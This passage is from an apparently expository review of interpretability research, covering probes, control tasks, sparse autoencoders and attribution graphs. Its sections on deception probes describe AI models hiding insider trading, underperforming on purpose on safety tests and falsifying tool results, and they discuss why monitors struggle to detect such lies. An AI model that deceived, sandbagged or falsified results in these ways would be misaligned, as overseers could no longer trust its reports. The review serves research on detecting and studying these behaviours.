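Fitting selects whatever weights separate the examples best, so $w$ need not be the direction in which the network represents Texas. Suppose one number in the activation encodes Texas plus some noise, and another encodes only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives a large weight to a number that carries no information about Texas. Across 150 probes, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the weights pointed far from the direction in which the two classes differed (median cosine 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 means the same direction).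 The difference between the two classes' average activations was a much more stable guide.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned and not what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

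| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe did 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points better on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had computed the parts of speech. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real task than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real-task and random-tag accuracy was larger for the second (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

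Control tasks have been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, which a model that only memorises would solve best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective method, though other tests had rated it the most selective. The paper questions whether success on a control task can be credited to the probe alone.

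The random-label control also can't detect a probe that calculates the answer instead of memorising it. Suppose an activation holds 36 along one direction and 59 along another, and the network hasn't added them. A linear probe that weights the two directions equally can still tell whether the sum exceeds 90. It would pass the control, because adding the numbers doesn't help it predict random labels. Its selectivity would be high even though the network encodes the two numbers but not the fact about their sum. This is a counterexample to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, which takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

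A network may compute a property without using it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, most of a concept's representation had little effect on the model's answers. A probe could accurately read the concept from that part, so high probe accuracy is not evidence that the model used the concept to answer. To show that it did, researchers have to intervene on the representation and check whether the answers change.

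### Answers that can be decoded early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a reasoning model's final answer becomes predictable. Their main models were the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's eventual answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the activations so far, by cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer at once, and by giving the partial text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

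An ordinary linear probe on one token's activation predicted R1's MMLU answers with 31.9% accuracy, barely above chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation and classifies the weighted combination, reached 88.0%, averaged over positions in the reasoning. The same probe trained on random labels got 28.2%, and the researchers concluded that the attention probe wasn't solving the questions itself. But this control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. In their control, words from the training set recurred in the test set, so a probe could score well by memorising each word's label. Here the test questions were new, so no probe, however powerful, could have used random labels to predict the answers.

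On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in growth rate between the probe's accuracy and the reader's. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which fits the idea that models need written reasoning for harder questions. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

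In one example, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to one option. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

Early in the MMLU questions, the probe clearly beat Gemini, which read the text. The comparison favours the probe, though, because the researchers told Gemini not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" until the text leaned towards an option. Forced answering, which interrupts the model to make it answer, did about as well as the probe without using activations. When the two disagreed at the start of R1's MMLU reasoning, forced answering was right more often. Anyone able to interrupt the model could therefore have obtained the early answer, even though it was missing from the text.

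Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident and the text doesn't reveal it, but the remaining text can still change the answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. The text and the probe both switched to another option once the model accounted for the version, so stopping at 90% would have kept the mistake. Such reversals seem to be uncommon, since stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy. The text also gave some sign of confidence. When the probe stayed at or above 90% throughout a response, R1 changed course less than half as often per step as in its other responses.

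### Following a hint without mentioning it

Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint reveals the hint's influence, but requires a second run. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether a probe could detect that influence from the hinted run alone. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with hints that cited an expert, attributed an answer to the model or appeared in metadata. They ran each model on every question once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. They labelled a hinted run "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when given the hint, and "aligned" if it also chose that option without the hint. For the expert and metadata hints, they dropped runs whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

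A motivated run and an aligned run can look the same in text, because both argue for the hinted option. A probe on activations from just before the reasoning began separated the two kinds of run about as well as the text reader, GPT-5-nano, which received the whole prompt, reasoning and answer, along with a description of the hint. A probe on activations from the end outperformed the reader, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and slightly for Llama. When the early probe also had to rule out cases in which the model would resist the hint, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, which is well above chance but too low for reliable detection.

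This result shows less of an advantage for activations than it appears to. The probe learned from thousands of labelled runs with the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison. Also, a hint towards the correct option will usually produce an aligned run, and a hint towards a wrong option will usually produce a motivated one, at least when the model knows the subject. A probe that detected only whether the hinted option was correct could therefore score well. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the behaviour. Their main probe was also non-linear, and linear probes generally did worse, mostly before the reasoning began.

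Their experiment also shows that a probe can decode information the model doesn't act on. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could identify the hinted option in more than 86% of cases for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had rejected the hint. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose back to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The probe's accuracy alone can't show that the hint then affects the choice.

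### Right answers inside wrong reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used a more direct method than a probe. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the activation at one token of the reasoning into the last position of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all those Llama got wrong with written reasoning, at least one copied activation led to the right answer.

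The 99.5% figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because a problem counts as recovered if any copy works. The researchers tried every token at about half the layers, well over 2,000 attempts on a typical problem. When they replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those attempts still gave the right answer. The copied activations clearly matter, but with thousands of tries, some successes will come from just disturbing the network.

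It is also unclear what the activations contain. Activations from early tokens worked best, especially when the model had room to write. Copying succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model then wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8% when it gave only an answer. An early activation may therefore do little more than switch the model from answering at once to reasoning step by step, which would give it a second attempt at the problem. Mehrafarin and colleagues did not compare their method with a reader of the text, so the study can't show that activations reveal more than a capable model could work out from the flawed reasoning.

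Mehrafarin and Konstas followed this up in November 2026 by training linear probes to predict the outcome of each copy on 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and film recommendations. The mean AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Since early tokens succeed more often, a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position. They therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control, shuffling the outcome labels among tokens at the same position in different chains. Control probes reached only about 0.55, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

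For each question, they also averaged the successful activations, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the answer-only activation to point in the resulting direction. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved with written reasoning. But they had used the correct answer to sort the successes from the failures, so on a yes-or-no question the direction might encode little more than the correct answer. Accuracy did not improve when they used a direction averaged over a whole task or tried to predict the direction from the prompt.

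### Probes for deception

A probe for deception would be more useful than one for exam answers, because a monitor can't trust a deceptive model's text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple statements of fact. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained the probe to distinguish between the two cases, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. The probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 in quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test.

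Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets. The mean AUC was 0.689. The highest was 0.984, on a dataset where the model played a game of convincing someone, and the lowest was 0.374, on one where it had a motive to lie about known facts. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probe also wrongly flagged fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company.

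The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of facts or layer. Probes for specific kinds of deception, such as lying under pressure, raised the mean AUC to 0.797 when the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they named the kind of deception in advance and generated test cases for it, the matching probe was among the top three for only eight of the 16 kinds. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A high score on familiar examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will recognise a new kind of lie.

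A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases or raise many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. In 10,000 neutral turns, the 2% setting would produce about 200 false alarms.

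In that test, a Gemini model did the falsifying, but the researchers replayed its text through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations. The probe could only pick up what GLM could infer from the text. It worked as an inexpensive text monitor, and its success is no evidence about Gemini's internal state.

### Who decides what counts as a lie?

A label for deception is harder to check than a label for "Texas" because it requires a claim about what the model believes and intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to evaluate a deception probe. Chughtai had also worked on the 2025 probe. The paper is concerned with detecting strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but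 a stick insect that misleads predators does not. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the insect.

Role-play makes the labels even less certain. In one test from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who tells the President that a facility is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a lie and added stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse. MASK labels the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction. If so, a good deception probe should not flag the answer, but it would be marked wrong for not flagging it.

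A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They concluded that the model was better described as mistaken about its identity than as lying. In another case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. The model gave a wrong answer, then said it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. An evaluation that scored only the chosen letter would count this as deception, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

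Researchers could instead look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. This avoids having to judge intent but still requires knowing what the model believes. They could also label a response as deceptive when the model openly plans to deceive in its chain of thought. Those labels are usually clear, but they mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan. A probe tested against them might detect only the deception that a reader could have found in the text.

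## Sparse features learned without labels

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers train it on many activations to find a set of directions, so that they can add a few together to rebuild each activation. After training, they work out what each direction stands for.

### Why neurons are hard to read

Looking at which texts activate each neuron in a layer's MLP often fails to show what the neuron represents, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

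One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a tiny network trained to compress a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then recover the list as $\operatorname{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. The network can place the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

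$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

It reads each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with $h$. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. With $b = 0$, this gives:

| Features active at strength 1 | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
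| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone can be read perfectly. When two are active, each reads at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%.

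Larger networks have much more room for features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in magnitude, so one active feature barely affects the reading of another, though these effects add up when many features are active.

The case for superposition in real models is mostly indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that real layers contain a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, as the toy model predicts, but treats it as much less certain that the geometry carries over. Polysemantic neurons can also form without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the network has to divide its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$.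 If it responds to two kinds, the network always divides its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to predict text therefore favours the neuron that responds to two kinds. When the researchers trained networks that could activate only one neuron at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The encoder calculates the strength of feature $i$ as

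$$f_i = \operatorname{ReLU}\bigl(e_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\bigr),$$

and the decoder adds up the feature directions $d_i$ in proportion to their strengths:

$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but more error. The penalty uses the sum of feature strengths instead of the number of active features because a count changes in jumps, which leaves no slope for training to follow. Some later designs keep the $k$ strongest features and set the others to zero.

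The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If a direction is present with strength $a$ and doesn't overlap with any other, its share of the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes zero.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons they studied, and looked most closely at an autoencoder with 4,096 features. They chose a fairly weak method because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself can't access, much as a powerful probe can compute an answer that the network hasn't. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended it to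 Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature a direction but no label. To find a label, researchers run the language model on a lot of text, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. They can test the label by having a model use it to predict how active the feature will be on each token, then comparing the predictions with the actual values.

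A feature's automatic label can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated Italian from non-Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A label can also be too broad. Another feature was labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, but it detected some English words rather than the concept. It identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond at all to the French phrase.

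A label based on a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in a 2025 report of negative results, say that small activations often don't seem interpretable. They also warn against judging an autoencoder by the average quality of its labels, because the average gives equal weight to features that are always active and features that almost never are. An autoencoder can therefore score well even if its most frequently active features make no sense.

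### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder takes in a layer's input and predicts that layer's output, usually for the MLP. If the MLP receives $x$ and produces $y$, the transcoder learns

$$y \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

again with a penalty on active features. Each feature then works like a rule: when a certain pattern is present in the input, add this direction to the output.

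Suppose an MLP receives a vector that represents Dallas and adds the Texas direction. An autoencoder trained on the output would show that Texas was present, but not where it came from. A transcoder could have a feature that responds to Dallas and writes Texas. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how features influence one another across layers. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "Austin" answer with a cross-layer version, whose features can write to several later layers. But a transcoder learns only to match the MLP's output, so it may compute that output differently than the MLP does.

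### Features linked to reasoning

Several groups have looked for features that explain what happens when a model reasons. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) gave two old open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, school-level arithmetic problems, both with and without three worked examples at the start of the prompt. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 2, converted it into sparse features, and copied some feature strengths from the run with examples into the run without them. They measured how this changed the log-probability of the correct answer.

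In the larger model, copying two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2 in one setting, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. In the smaller model, copying features did not reliably help and often hurt. The study concludes that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they can't show whether written reasoning matches the computation. The copied features may simply have carried information from the worked examples, such as what an answer should look like. Randomly chosen features also often worked better than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues give an example in which "confidence" improves from 1.2 to 4.3. These figures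 are apparently the gains in log-probability from top-ranked and random features, respectively. They infer that the useful information is spread over many features. If so, a researcher can't find the reasoning by looking at the few features that changed most. The labels were also little help. In the larger model, predictions based on them had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.056 for the prompt with examples and −0.013 for the other prompt.

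He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) got a much larger effect from a single feature in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They told a model either to answer directly or to think step by step, and compared the features active at the first generated token. They boosted the most promising features one at a time on training problems and selected one that helped. In the main test, they told the model to answer directly and boosted this feature only while the model generated its first token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems and, in brackets, the average number of tokens generated.

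| Model | Direct answer | Direct, feature boosted | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

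The token counts matter as much as the accuracy, because the boosted models solved more problems by writing out steps, even though the prompt told them not to. The feature seems to trigger written reasoning. This is a discovery about the network, but it doesn't reveal any reasoning steps missing from the text.

He and colleagues tested whether the feature only detected the style of reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything, and the feature was less active than when the model answered directly. Prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it strongly.

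They also compared the feature with a simpler alternative, the average difference between activations under the two prompts. On GSM8K, adding this difference brought Llama 3.1 8B to 68.4%, close to the feature's 73.3%, but did not help Qwen3-4B. The comparison somewhat favours the feature, since the researchers had tried many candidates and kept one that worked.

Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step cut its GSM8K accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%. Part of that drop may come from a limit on answer length. On GPQA, where boosting the features gave no consistent gain, Qwen3-4B's step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a 512-token limit cut most of them off. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, suppression could have lowered accuracy by causing more answers to be cut off, since their average length rose from 421 to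 479 tokens. But accuracy also fell from 98.8% to 62.8% on a set of logic puzzles, where the answers got shorter.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, are more sceptical. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Counting small effects, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

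For each feature that passed this test, they had Gemini 3 Pro write ordinary text that would activate the feature and paraphrase reasoning so that it wouldn't. Gemini succeeded for all 248 features they tried. Many of these features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The sparsity penalty is one reason an autoencoder can capture a cue that accompanies reasoning but miss the rest of the reasoning. Suppose every piece of reasoning contains the same cue, such as the word "wait", at strength 1 in a single direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but it varies so much that it is spread evenly over 400 directions, with strength 0.05 in each. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder keeps the cue at 0.9 and sets everything else to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised autoencoder.

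Ma and colleagues set a strict standard. A feature fails once the other model finds a handful of counterexamples, and many useful features might fail that test. Their result is also compatible with the steering study. Boosting a feature that detects "Let's break down" could make the model write something similar, and the model would then continue by reasoning. Ma and colleagues do show that a feature doesn't necessarily represent reasoning just because it is more active during reasoning.

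### What the autoencoder leaves out

The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly, and the missing part can matter. Smith, Rajamanoharan et al. found that linear probes trained on rebuilt activations recognised harmful requests in unfamiliar settings significantly less well than probes trained on the originals. He et al. worked around the same problem by keeping the original activation and adding only the change that boosting the feature made to the rebuilt version.

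A small reconstruction error doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features, although they accounted for 71% of the variance.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's size. In a larger autoencoder, a feature that covers a broad topic often splits into several narrower ones, and no size is obviously correct. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

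Researchers call another fault absorption. Suppose the activation for "Dallas" contains a Dallas direction and a Texas direction at right angles, each at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each gives a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation at strength $\sqrt2$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a Dallas feature that includes the Texas direction, and the general Texas feature stays off for Dallas while still responding to Houston. Someone watching the Texas feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented Texas.

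### Do they beat a simple probe?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so in 2025 two groups tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task. One group, at DeepMind, tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to put a harmful passage in capital letters.

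Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single sparse feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

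Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from identifying the emotion in a tweet to determining whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data, then repeated the choice with sparse-feature probes included. The probes did best on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average performance on the final test. They also gave no overall benefit when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, which is where the researchers had expected readable features to help most.

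An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for sparse features when it combined them across all the tokens of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result when they combined sparse features this way but gave the ordinary probe only the last token. Sparse features then beat the ordinary probe on 19.6% of 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probe use every token too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

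### Finding what nobody looked for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these tests measured the wrong thing. A probe for harmful requests starts with a human concept and thousands of labelled examples, and it has access to everything in the activation, so it would be surprising if a method without labels outperformed it. Peng and colleagues state the alternative in the title of their 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

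The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued in an exchange about the DeepMind results that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make probes generalise better. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers should depend on only a few concepts, rather than whether the autoencoder had found the right ones. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the large gap still counted against the method, because if a simple probe could find a useful direction for harmful intent, the autoencoder should have come close. He agreed that most of the good applications so far were in discovery.

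There is some evidence that sparse features learned without labels can reveal problems in datasets. The DeepMind team used them to discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature whose classifications often differed from the official labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and three language models voting together judged 25% of a sample to be mislabelled. An ordinary probe also revealed the labelling errors, but the feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately, presumably because it had not been trained on the wrong labels.

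Marks thinks that discovery accounts for only about a third of interpretability's expected value, and that more would come from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. A model that outputs what it internally represents as true and one that outputs what the user wants to hear may behave identically on all the available data. A probe can't learn the difference from such data, but a person might recognise it among features that the autoencoder already separated. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used this approach to remove the influence of gender from an occupation classifier without any gender labels. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too.

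Sparse autoencoders remained in wide use in 2026, even as hopes for them shrank. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said that the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks with measurable results. The same team released a new collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3 in 2025, and both He and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used it. Qwen-Scope, a 2026 paper listed in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), presents sparse features as tools for developing language models.

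Few people in the debate still defend the original hope that sparse autoencoders would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. Marks and the DeepMind team both now compare them to clustering, which groups data usefully but doesn't guarantee that the groups are real. They still disagree about how often sparse autoencoders will reveal something that a careful search through the model's text would miss. In one exercise where researchers had to find a model's hidden objective, searching its training data by meaning was a good substitute for sparse features.

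## Tracing the steps to an answer with attribution graphs

Sparse features can show that a network represents Texas while it completes the Dallas prompt, but a list of active features doesn't show whether Texas led to the answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) explained how to build one. On the same day, Lindsey and colleagues published the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that the Dallas and addition examples come from.

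### A substitute for the MLPs

Tracing through an MLP is difficult because its neurons are polysemantic and respond non-linearly to their inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all the MLPs at once. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If feature $i$ in layer $k$ has strength $a_i^k$ and writes the direction $d_i^{k\to\ell}$ to layer $\ell$, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

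$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i a_i^k\, d_i^{k\to\ell} .$$

The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Running the network with the transcoder in place of the MLPs lets errors build up from layer to layer. In a small 18-layer test model, the best such replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. (The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones.)

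The replacement is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers also hold the attention weights, and the factors by which the network rescales its activations, fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then reproduces the original network's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features miss.

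### Calculating an edge

With attention and rescaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is proportional to its strength. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input. For two features at the same position, with no attention head in between, the weight is the dot product of everything the source writes before the target's layer with the direction $e_t$ that the target reads:

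$$w_{s\to t} = \Bigl(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell_s\to\ell}\Bigr)\cdot e_t .$$

When an attention head carries the signal from position $j$ to position $i$, it maps each direction $d$ to $A_{ij} W_O W_V d$. The full edge weight is the sum over all direct routes, including those through several heads in a row. Routes through other features are counted in separate edges.

Suppose a Dallas feature has strength 2 and writes the vector $(1, 0.5)$, and a Texas feature reads along $(0.6, 0.4)$. The weight between them is the dot product, $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, and the edge is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. If the Texas feature also receives 0.5 from a "state" feature and −0.3 from an error node, its total input is 1.8, which determines whether it becomes active.

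Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the parts that have little influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target. Dallas then accounts for $1.6/2.4 = 67\%$ of the influence on Texas. If Texas accounts for 40% of the influence on "Austin", Dallas has about 27% by that route. With all these shares in a matrix $M$, the total influence over routes of every length is

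$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes in a graph tenfold, and the graph then explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in that network, usually by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the Haiku study, they finalized the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

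### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

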